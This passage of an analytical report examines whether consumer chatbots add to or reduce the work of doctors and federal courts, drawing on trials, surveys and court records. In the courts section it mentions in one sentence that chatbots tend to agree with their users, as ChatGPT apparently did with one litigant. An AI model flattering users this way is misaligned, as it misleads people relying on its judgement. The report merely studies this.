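Both surveys are weak evidence. If the 109 physicians had answered like the other 62, about 21 of them would have chosen "very clearly", so the gap in the first answer amounts to six people. It is also odd that so few chatbot users would change a physician's impression of patients in general. Only 13% of patients answered their survey, and those with the link were less likely to answer than those without it. Hospital records also showed that patients with the link collected their medicines and completed their tests as often as the others,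 so the fall in compliance appears only in what patients and physicians reported.

Still, the chatbot may have raised patients' expectations, which could explain their answers. Of the users who answered the survey, 84% called the chatbot very helpful. A person who has just read a detailed reply on her phone may expect the physician to discuss the same points. Nine minutes is too short for that, so the physician has to take longer or leave her dissatisfied.

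### Whether visits became longer

The trial's preregistered plan, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), listed visit length as a primary outcome, along with prescriptions and tests. *Directional AI Advice* reports results for prescriptions and tests, but for visit length it gives only the nine-minute average. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether the chatbot saved physicians time or took up more of it.

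Even a careful comparison of visit lengths might have missed part of the effect. When a physician has a full waiting room, extra minutes with one patient often shorten the next patient's visit. Since the economists mixed patients with and without the link in the same queue, both groups could have lost minutes. The patients of the 62 other physicians would again have been a useful comparison, because no chatbot user from the trial was ahead of them.

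In another Chinese trial, researchers timed consultations and found that a different kind of tool clearly shortened them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 participants (mostly patients, with some family members and other carers) and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed the patient for about three and a half minutes, usually over nine exchanges, then gave the specialist a report with the medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it.

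Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists also had to read the PreA report, which took 15 seconds. In the comparison group, they spent about 4 seconds reading a slip that gave only the patient's age and sex. Including reading time, specialists spent 3.39 minutes per patient in the PreA group, 24% less than the 4.48 minutes in the comparison group.

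Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, while similar colleagues outside it saw 24.8. Doctors were not randomly assigned to take part, so part of the difference may come from faster doctors joining. But the difference is also what one would expect in a crowded hospital, where a doctor who finishes early calls the next patient. Time per case fell, and the specialists used the time saved to see more people. Patients waited about 34 minutes in both groups.

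Patients who used PreA were also more satisfied than those who did not, averaging 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.41. Tao and colleagues found no detectable change in the tests and treatments that specialists recorded, although many of the notes were incomplete. Both results differ from those in Sichuan, where patients were less satisfied and had more tests.

The results most likely differ because of who received the chatbot's output. PreA did work that the specialist would otherwise have done, and the specialist read its report before seeing the patient. In the Sichuan trial, the chatbot advised the patient but gave the physician nothing, so any time saved depended on how well the patient remembered and explained what she had read. The trials also differed in nearly every other way. PreA's developers had refined it with patients, nurses and doctors, its conversations were longer, and everyone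 in two of the three groups was supposed to use it. Comparing the trials therefore cannot prove that the report caused the difference in results, but it would still be a mistake to cite PreA's 28.7% as the time that ordinary chatbots save doctors.

The saving may also depend on how much time doctors have with each patient. In a visit of under five minutes, questions about symptoms and past illnesses take up much of the time. A doctor with twenty minutes might spend the saved time on something else.

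A Google study by Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, looked at a tool closer to the Sichuan chatbot. It recruited Americans who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment through the company's health app. The analysis covers 802 adults and 866 conversations. Most participants used a chatbot instructed to explain what would happen at the visit and list questions for the doctor. The others used the same underlying model with minimal instructions.

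After the conversation, 73.8% of patients with the specialised chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those with the basic one. Similarly, 81.4% and 67.1% felt confident about what to ask. Both groups used a chatbot, so the difference is due to the instructions, and the study doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

Tan and colleagues did not measure the doctors' time. Three clinicians rated a sample of the conversations, but they were not treating the patients. Patients' answers about how prepared they felt had no significant correlation with the clinicians' ratings of quality. Of the people who responded to a follow-up survey two weeks later, only 59 had seen a doctor, and about seven in ten of those 59 said they had raised the topics they had prepared.

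If that share holds in a larger group, these lists of questions reach doctors. Tan and colleagues deliberately left taking the full medical history to the clinician, so their chatbot adds items to the visit without removing that task, which PreA shortened. According to *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, earlier research on informed patients is mixed, with visits sometimes slightly longer.

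Two registered trials may provide more direct evidence. Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, plan to compare consultation times and patient numbers in China with and without an AI tool, again one for the clinic, that interviews patients on a tablet. Burtch (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, describes an experiment on how physicians react when patients share a suggested diagnosis in online consultations, which is closer to what users of consumer AI do.

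### Tests are work for other experts

The Sichuan physicians may have created work for their colleagues even if they spent no longer with their patients. When a physician orders a test, someone has to draw the blood or take the scan, someone may have to interpret it, and a physician has to explain the result. All this time counts toward t, the expert time each person needs, even though ordering the test takes only a few seconds.

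About 600 of the hospital's 900 daily visits begin with an online booking. If the hospital sent the link to all these patients and they responded as they did in the trial, about 16 more visits a day would include a test. About 28 fewer would end in a prescription, which would save pharmacists some checking. There might also be seven fewer return visits, though that result is uncertain.

Whether this means more work overall depends on the type of test. A machine does most of a routine blood count, but a radiologist has to read an MRI scan. The economists report how many visits included a test and what the tests cost, but not how much staff time they took. Some tests may have found a disease early enough to avoid harder work later. The effect on the total workload is therefore uncertain, although some work did move from the pharmacy to the laboratory and the scanner.

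The extra testing may also have lasted. The economists looked at the same patients' later visits to the hospital from October to December 2025, months after the link had expired. Those who had received the link were as likely as the others to get a prescription, but 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, from an average of 21%. Chance could explain this gap. If it is real, some patients had kept asking for tests or had gone on using other chatbots.

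### Everyone had already booked

The hospital sent the link only after a patient had made an appointment, so s, the share of people who take a problem to an expert, was settled before the chatbot could affect it. Patients missed 6.6% of their appointments, and those with the link were no more likely to miss one. The finding would be much stronger if the trial had included people who were still deciding whether to go, because these patients had already arranged a visit, typically for the next day.

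Suppose that 1,000 people in the area would normally book, and that ChatGPT or DeepSeek reassures 100 of them enough to stay at home. The hospital would lose a tenth of its visits, but the economists' comparison would not show the loss, because they randomise only the 900 who still book. It also would not show an increase if chatbots sent the hospital 100 additional patients. Tao and colleagues recruited people already at the hospital, and Tan and colleagues recruited people who wanted to prepare for an appointment, so their trials have the same limitation.

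The later records from Sichuan are slightly more relevant to the question. From October to December, 46% of the patients returned to the hospital, and the average was 1.24 visits per patient. Patients who had received the link returned about as often as those who had not. By then, however, neither group could open the hospital's chatbot, and most of those who had received the link had never used it.

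## Chatbot users deciding whether to see a doctor

Everyone in the Sichuan trial had already booked an appointment, so it can't show whether chatbots change who sees a doctor. Most of the evidence on that question comes from surveys of chatbot users and tests of how urgently chatbots tell people to seek care. Neither counts appointments, so both give only a rough idea of s, the share of people who take a problem to an expert.

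### How many people ask, and when

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, do so each week, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cites an OpenAI blog post with a higher weekly count of more than 230 million, which includes questions about wellness. Forty million a day adds up to 280 million over a week, so the average person in these counts asks on little more than one day a week.

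In China, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao handles more than 20 million health consultations a day, according to 第一财经's *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* (2026) ("Patients bring AI diagnoses to the consulting room: why do doctors sigh first?"). EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about another person's care.

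Most health questions that people ask chatbots, such as those about diets, insurance claims and side effects, have little to do with whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice on seeking care, cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot. Nearly one in five of those conversations involved someone's personal symptoms or a condition. If ChatGPT's users are similar, about 8 million of the 40 million people who ask it health questions each day are asking about symptoms or a condition.

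In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults, run and paid for by the nonprofit health policy organisation KFF, 29% said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier (KFF (2026)). In a KFF poll of 1,343 adults that February and March, 16% of all adults said they had used AI in the past year to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek care (KFF (2026)).

About as many people use chatbots before appointments as after. Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults in late 2025 with West Health, a group of nonprofits that aims to lower healthcare costs and is funded entirely by the philanthropists Gary and Mary West. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 59% of recent users had done research with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% had afterwards.

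Chatbot use after an appointment can also create work for doctors. According to a Tebra report cited in EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026), when people sought a second opinion after an appointment, they made another doctor's visit about half the time. Tebra sells software to medical practices.

According to OpenAI, seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Most conversations would fall outside those hours even if people asked at random times, so this is weaker evidence of unmet need than it sounds. Gallup's data are more helpful, with 42% of recent users saying they had turned to AI because they wanted help outside normal business hours.

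### What users say they did next

Gallup asked recent users whether, in the past 30 days, AI advice had led them not to see a provider "you otherwise would have seen", and 14% said yes (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). The question usefully excludes people who never meant to go, but it doesn't count those who saw a doctor because of AI advice. The closest figure for that group is the 22% who said AI had helped them identify issues earlier, some of whom may have seen a doctor as a result.

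West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) adds that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". But respondents could answer only yes or no, so 84% is probably the share who said no. That share would include people who asked about a cold and never considered seeing a doctor.

West Health estimates that the 14% who reported skipping a visit represent about 14 million adults, but 14% of its estimated 66 million AI health users is only about 9 million. The 14 million figure is probably based on a broader definition of a user, since the skipped-visit question had a sample of 2,407, or 43% of everyone surveyed.

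The average American adult made 4.2 visits a year in the older survey data that Suziedelyte used, which comes to about 92 million visits a month for today's adult population. If 14 million people each skipped one visit in a month, the total would fall by about 15%, which would be remarkable. Clinics should notice such a drop unless other users' extra visits made up for it. Some respondents probably also exaggerated how firmly they had planned to go.

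In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who used AI for physical health said they followed up with a professional, as did 42% of those who used it for mental health. These figures do not show how the chatbot affected that decision, because some of the 58% would have seen a doctor anyway, and some of those who did not follow up had questions that did not need a doctor.

Young adults were the least likely to follow up. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health, and 21% had used it without seeing a doctor afterwards. So nearly six in ten young users did not follow up, compared with about four in ten users of all ages. But 38% of young users said a major reason for using AI was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Without a chatbot, many of these young users might have received no advice.

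Gallup found a similar pattern by income. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Much of this use comes from people who would not otherwise have seen a doctor.

A May 2026 survey by eHealth, an online health insurance seller, comes closest to measuring both how often AI advice leads people to get care and how often it leads them not to. According to EMARKETER, 37% of people who used AI for health guidance said the advice had led them not to get care, while 30% said the opposite. Another 27% said it had changed nothing, and 6% said they had changed something about care they were already receiving. EMARKETER gives no sample size. It concludes that users are more likely to forgo care than to pursue it, and warns of false reassurance.

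### Who would have gone anyway

Subtracting 30 from 37 doesn't show that chatbots reduce visits, because someone who says the advice led her not to get care may have been planning to stay at home already. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, told the Associated Press that she uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or monitor an ailment (Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*). For a minor problem, she might well have gone to work without asking a chatbot. Similarly, someone worried enough to describe chest pain to a chatbot might have called a doctor whatever it replied.

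Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, put the problem well in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here*: "The question is without it, what would you have done?" The next table combines eHealth's percentages with two sets of made-up answers to his question. At those percentages, 370 of 1,000 users say the advice led them not to get care and 300 say it led them to get care.

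| | Would otherwise have gone (of 370) | Visits lost | Would otherwise have stayed home (of 300) | Visits gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most who stayed home would have done so anyway | 40% | 148 | 80% | 240 | +92 |
| Most who went would have gone anyway | 80% | 296 | 40% | 120 | −176 |

Both cases fit the survey equally well. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on two numbers that eHealth's percentages don't include. The percentages also count people rather than visits, as do those in the Flemish survey of web searchers.

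Even a real fall in visits may not reduce doctors' work if some of the patients come back sicker. In the table's second case, 176 fewer visits of 10 minutes each would save 1,760 minutes. But if delayed care led to hospital stays for just ten of the 296 people who skipped a visit (about 3%), and each stay took three hours of expert time, that would cancel the saving.

An emergency doctor in Henan province described one such patient to 第一财经. The man, in his thirties, had fatigue, a poor appetite and dark urine. He entered his symptoms into a chatbot and bought medicine based on its reply. About two weeks later, tests showed liver enzymes at more than ten times the normal limit, and he had to be admitted to hospital, when an early appointment might have been enough. The doctor thought the medicine itself could harm the liver.

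One case can't show how often this happens, and staying at home is often harmless, as it seemed to be for minor infections in the Internet Doctor trial. But a 30-day survey such as Gallup's will record the skipped visit and miss most of what happens to the patient afterward.

### What clinicians see

*Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations* reports a survey of 355 clinicians and 254 patients by Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to hospitals. 60% of the clinicians said patients frequently or very frequently arrived having used AI for research, and 42% of the patients said they brought AI-generated information to appointments that often. The company also reports results by age, such as 81% for patients aged 18 to 24, but these groups must be small because the survey included only 254 patients.

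How the clinicians handled the information matters more for t, the expert time each person needs. Fifty-six percent said they review it and explain how it agrees or disagrees with the evidence they rely on, and another 31% said they review it and bring it into the discussion. Only 10% said they acknowledge it without a detailed review. Doctors showed much less interest when Wong and Cheung's patients in Hong Kong raised web searches, so doctors may now check more than they did then. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial reason to emphasise this checking, since it sells the kind of source that clinicians use to check AI advice.

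A survey of doctors by Fudan University's institute on ageing found a similar pattern in China. About 70% of the doctors had seen outpatients who had looked up health information with AI, according to 第一财经, which does not say who paid for the survey. When their judgement differed from the chatbot's, 48% discussed its advice further with the patient, 20% explained the reasons for the difference in detail, and only 2.67% simply rejected the advice. The published percentages fit a sample of 75 doctors or a multiple of 75, so the survey may have been small.

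A surgeon in Guangzhou told 第一财经 that before an operation for stomach cancer, the patient's family had read AI-generated material and demanded that he remove at least 30 lymph nodes. Some research links more thorough removal to better outcomes, but the right number depends on the stage of the cancer and on how many nodes the surgeon can find, which is lower in some early cancers. The family had a correct general fact but needed an expert to check whether it applied to this patient.

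The same surgeon thought patients who read up beforehand save him some basic explanation. A colleague in Beijing said most of her patients accept it when she says a diagnosis needs tests. Doctors' experience is therefore mixed, much as it was in the interviews with Flemish GPs about web searches.

The clearest claim of extra work comes from a February 2026 survey by Zocdoc, an online booking company for doctors. Particle.news' *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 83% of clinicians in the survey said they had had to correct errors from AI, and 63% said this added time to appointments. These figures are based on clinicians' impressions, not measured times. A doctor will remember having to argue with a chatbot's diagnosis but may not notice the questions a well-prepared patient didn't need to ask. The PreA trial measured the length of visits, but PreA was not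 consumer AI.

Clinicians also do not always know that a patient has used AI. In Zocdoc's survey, 23% of patients had hidden their use of AI from a clinician, most often because they feared being judged, and another 24% said they would hide it. A patient who turns down a treatment without mentioning the chatbot may take up as much of her doctor's time as one who mentions it, but the doctor will not record that time as spent on AI advice. The doctor also cannot correct the chatbot's mistakes if the patient does not mention them.

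### How triage errors send people to doctors or keep them away

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. If a chatbot is too cautious, it sends people to the doctor when they could have stayed at home (over-triage). If it is not cautious enough, people who need care stay away or go too late (under-triage). The errors a chatbot makes in tests should therefore give some indication of whether its advice raises or lowers s.

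In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it soon afterwards and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each one. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms, producing 960 responses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the emergency cases.

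ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the serious cases. *CARE-Bench* notes that, in the same test, it overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) went through the released data and found that the 51.6% came from just four scenarios, each in 16 versions. Two were about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of the 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. A physician who reviewed the cases for the paper disagreed that the asthma patient had to go straight to an emergency department.

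The test also differed from ordinary use. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same four scenarios on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the patient in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a single letter, the rate was 21%.

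In every free-text error, the reviewers scored the recommendation as C, meaning that the patient should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, for instance, the models' advice was to check her glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or she could not check them. Such advice may be too slow for some patients, but it still sends them to a doctor, so it moves work from the emergency department to a clinic and leaves s unchanged.

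For the number of visits, the important boundary is between A (home care) and everything else. The 64.8% crossed it because the chatbot told people who could have stayed at home to see someone. This figure is probably also based on few cases. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts eight scenarios from the test with a clear home-care label, which would make 128 responses.

Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, responded to the test by telling Axios that the latest GPT-5 models correctly refer nearly 99% of emergencies, and that real conversations usually run over several turns in which the model asks for more information. The 99% is hard to compare with the 51.6% without knowing which cases OpenAI used. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results support the point about conversations. Of the models' free-text answers, 60% made the urgency depend on something the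 patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question, so a test that stops after one reply can't measure what the models would have recommended next.

Linzmayer and colleagues tested 12 models on a much larger set of 527 cases with a clear answer, drawn from conversations, online posts and written scenarios. When the models replied in ordinary prose, they advised too little urgency in 14% to 36% of cases and too much in 2% to 8%. They were more cautious when they had to pick a label. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, advised too little urgency in 7% of cases when picking a label and 26% when replying in prose.

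The mix of cases in these results exaggerates chatbots' apparent tendency to keep people away from doctors. Of the 527 cases, 262 were emergencies, where the only triage error a model can make is to underestimate the urgency, and only 77 were suitable for home care. In everyday life, minor problems far outnumber emergencies.

A chatbot that makes errors at a higher rate on serious cases than on minor ones can still increase visits to doctors if most cases are minor. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about a new symptom, and 900 of them could safely stay at home. If the chatbot wrongly sends 10% of the 900 to a doctor and wrongly reassures 30% of the other 100, it adds 90 needless visits and prevents 30 necessary ones, a net increase of 60. This assumes that everyone would have chosen correctly without the chatbot. If 20% of the 900 would have gone to a doctor needlessly on their own, the same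 chatbot would halve the number of needless visits, from 180 to 90.

Newer models rarely send minor cases straight to an emergency department. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (October 2026) tested five models on 453 conversations, 134 of which were not emergencies. Each model advised immediate emergency care in between zero and six of those 134. In another 180 conversations, the need for emergency care depended on facts the user had not yet given, and each model advised going immediately in between 21 and 63 of them. The results do not show how many of the 134 users would have gone to an ordinary clinic, where most needless visits would probably occur.

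Most chatbot users have a free version, so the default model's scores matter more than those of the best models. OpenAI reported in June that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

Chatbots could reduce needless visits without missing as many emergencies if they sent users to a doctor only when the chatbot was unsure, but this requires a reliable sign of doubt. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. A later test shows some progress. In *ELICITED* (2026), an August test in which models gathered information over a conversation, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported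 lower confidence when they severely underestimated how urgent a case was.

Missing facts may be easier to fix. US users have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT since July 2026 (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). With her records connected, the chatbot could have taken the hypothetical chemotherapy patient's treatment into account when she asked about her fever, even if she didn't mention it. The hospital would have taken one more call that night, but her doctors might have avoided treating an emergency eighteen hours later.

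## People suing without a lawyer in US federal courts

US federal courts number every case, log every paper filed in it and note whether each side has a lawyer. These records show how many people went to court without a lawyer before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (N × s), though not who used a chatbot. They also give a rough measure of the work in each case (t).

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005 and 46 million docket entries, which record events in a case such as motions, responses and orders. They left out cases brought by prisoners and mass product-liability suits, which follow different patterns.

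For almost two decades, about 11% of the remaining cases had a party without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* lists 41,788. The difference of 298 equals the number of such cases in the Northern District of Florida, which Shah and Levy excluded because a mass filing there in 2020 would have distorted the trend.

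Nearly all the growth came from people starting lawsuits. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. A tool that makes it easier to write a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, would have this effect, because it would change how often people sue more than how often they are sued.

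In all but six states, self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 exceeded the highest annual count before ChatGPT. The increase was most extreme in Vermont, from about 45 cases a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Almost all the new plaintiffs there were immigrants asking the court to make the government decide applications that had been pending for months or years. Online guides explained how to do this with AI. One Reddit user described drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to polish them.

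Vermont's records come closest to direct evidence that chatbots produce lawsuits, but the delays also gave people a reason to sue, and they learned from the guides where to file. Without Vermont, the national share in fiscal 2024 would have been only half a percentage point lower.

### How cheaper drafting creates lawsuits

Shah and Levy explain the increase with a simple model. A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, do the work herself or drop the matter. She hires a lawyer if the fee is no more than what the lawyer is worth to her:

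**value of a lawyer = (expected result with a lawyer − expected result alone) + cost of her own effort**

AI makes it easier for a litigant to represent herself and may improve the result she can get alone. Both reduce the value of a lawyer to her. If a lawyer's fee is p and AI reduces the lawyer's value by a, people who previously valued a lawyer at between p and p + a will now represent themselves.

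Suppose a lawyer charges $9,000. One woman expects to win $12,000 with a lawyer and $4,000 alone, and she values the time and trouble of preparing the case herself at $5,000. She hires the lawyer and comes out $3,000 ahead. If a chatbot reduces the value of that time and trouble to $500, suing alone leaves her $3,500 ahead, so she doesn't hire the lawyer. A second woman expects to win $6,000 with a lawyer and $2,000 alone. Before chatbots, she would have lost $3,000 either way, so she wouldn't have sued. With a chatbot, she sues alone and comes out $1,500 ahead.

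The second woman adds a case to the court's workload, while the first only switches from a lawyer to representing herself. Her switch may still create more work for the court, because judges read self-represented litigants' papers generously and give guidance that a lawyer would otherwise provide.

The records suggest that new plaintiffs like the second woman outnumber those who switch. If all of the roughly 18,000 extra self-represented cases had come from people dropping their lawyers, cases with lawyers on both sides should have fallen by about 9%, but Shah and Levy found them roughly flat. New clients may have replaced some people who dropped their lawyers, but that matters more for the demand for paid lawyers than for the number of cases before judges.

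Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, is one of the new plaintiffs. He wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son, but the roughly 80 lawyers and legal organisations he contacted would not take the cases. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025 and later partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits dismissed. His suits reflect latent demand, like that among patients who have no regular doctor, and they add to the courts' work whether or not he has a good case.

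The model also allows for people who learn from a chatbot that they have a claim. They raise N, whereas cheaper drafting raises s, the share of people with a claim who take it to court. Court records can't separate the two effects because the records begin when someone files.

If the model is right, self-representation should grow most in the types of case where many people already found a lawyer barely worth the fee. So Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT. The "simple" half, where self-representation was more common, includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. The "complex" half includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple half but barely moved in the complex half. This fits the model, but a rise in poverty might produce a similar pattern, because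 people with patents can usually afford lawyers.

### More papers in the same time

Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because many of the recent ones haven't finished. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen. Cases filed years ago have all ended, and their average length is a year. Among cases filed nine months ago, only the short ones have ended, so the finished cases average six months. Comparing the two averages would make courts seem twice as fast as before, even though their speed hadn't changed.

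Shah and Levy correct for this by following every case for the same length of time. Their main comparison covers only the first 180 days of each case and leaves out cases filed less than 180 days before the data ended on 31 December 2025. Their results on wins, losses and settlements therefore describe only the cases that ended within about six months.

After ChatGPT's release, courts resolved about the same proportion of self-represented cases within 180 days of filing as they had from 2015 to 2019. In the 54 of 94 federal district courts with complete docket data, however, self-represented cases filed from April to June 2025 averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up 38% from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The total number of entries per court from such cases rose by 158%.

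Docket entries per court rose to 2.58 times their old level and entries per case to 1.38 times, so the number of self-represented cases per court grew by 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 = 1.87). On a logarithmic scale, the increase in cases accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in docket entries, and the increase in entries per case accounts for the other third.

The next table makes the same calculation for simple and complex cases. The last column divides entries per court by entries per case.

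| Self-represented cases | Entries per court, per quarter | Entries per case | Implied cases per court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple types | 802 → 2,234 | 16.4 → 24.3 | 49 → 92 |
| Complex types | 227 → 413 | 19.0 → 19.2 | 12 → 22 |
| All | 1,029 → 2,647 | 16.9 → 23.3 | 61 → 114 |

Simple cases account for nearly all the growth in entries per case. But the implied number of complex cases per court also rose by about 80%, which seems to conflict with Shah and Levy's statement that the surge is essentially absent from complex categories. Vermont may explain part of this rise, because its immigration suits count as complex. If its court is among the 54, its roughly 1,000 cases a year would account for about half the increase.

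The 158% also comes from a single quarter, the latest that Shah and Levy could fully observe. Across the whole period from late 2022 to mid-2025, the average increase in entries per court was 64%.

A docket entry is only a rough guide to a judge's time, because a one-line scheduling notice and a hundred-page motion each count as one entry. t rose by less than 38% if the extra entries are mostly short notices, and by more if chatbots have made each motion longer. Shah told Law360 Pulse that the cases might contain more pages as well as more motions, but he and Levy have not published page counts.

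### Polished complaints that judges dismiss

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar surge across about 2.8 million federal cases. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT and 16.94% afterwards, and their share reached 22.30% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025. When ChatGPT came out, the share began to climb by about three percentage points a year, with no clear immediate jump. One might expect this pattern if people took up chatbots gradually.

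He then examined the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. He looked for sentences of unusually even length, words common in AI-written prose, and a varied vocabulary. He labeled a complaint "AI-flagged" if its combined score on these three measures was high enough. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so the useful figure is the increase in the share of complaints flagged, which was 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 points for those on court templates, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

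Cohen-Sasson compared flagged and unflagged complaints that were written freely after ChatGPT's release. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. Yet among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also ended sooner, with 47.8% over before the defendant had answered the complaint, compared with 39.0% of the others.

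Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others. The first figure is based on only three wins in 47 cases, so it provides almost no evidence about whether AI helps or hurts at that stage.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are better at writing legal-sounding prose than at setting out the facts of a particular dispute, which a federal judge needs to decide whether a claim is plausible. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases that people would once have abandoned halfway through the paperwork. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, as ChatGPT apparently did with Graciela Dela Torre about her lawyer's letter. He can't distinguish between these explanations with his data.

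Cohen-Sasson's results may also exaggerate the difference in dismissal rates between flagged and unflagged complaints. Flagged complaints became more common every year, so they are newer on average. Among newer cases, those that have already ended are disproportionately ones that ended quickly, and many quick endings are early dismissals. Flagged cases could therefore have a higher dismissal rate even if judges treated both kinds identically. Cohen-Sasson warns that unfinished cases may affect his results, but unlike Shah and Levy, he doesn't track every case for the same length of time. With their method, the share of self-represented cases that judges dismissed rose only from about 60% to 63%.

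### Whether an early dismissal saves work

A case that ends before the defendant answers involves no trial or dispute over evidence, so it should take less of a judge's time than one that continues. But someone at the court still has to read the complaint, work out what the plaintiff is alleging and explain why the law gives no remedy. A confused three-page complaint may be quicker to reject than a fluent thirty-page one with a citation in every paragraph. The defendant's lawyers may also have worked on the case, since they usually ask a judge to dismiss a case before answering the complaint.

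The time saved when more cases end early would not offset the growth in cases, even on generous assumptions. Suppose a case that ends early takes three hours of a court's time and any other case takes ten. The average is about 7.3 hours if 39% of cases end early and about 6.6 hours if 48% do, a saving of 9%. With 87% more cases, total time would still rise by about 71%. This calculation overstates the saving because it assumes that all cases now end early as often as the flagged ones do.

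The docket data give another reason to doubt that early dismissals have reduced the work in the average case. Courts finish the same proportion of self-represented cases within 180 days as before, and the number of docket entries per case has risen. Early dismissals probably save work in some cases, but litigants who file repeated motions seem to add more work than those dismissals save.

James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he thinks she wrote with AI. The court and his firm spent time on every version. The court struck most of them and then threw out the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

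A dismissed plaintiff can also appeal, which passes the work to other judges. Appeals by self-represented litigants rose by 9% in fiscal 2025 to 20,878, half of all new federal appeals, according to U.S. Courts. That total includes kinds of cases that Shah and Levy didn't study, so it doesn't show how many of the new plaintiffs appealed.

### Debt, politics and other explanations

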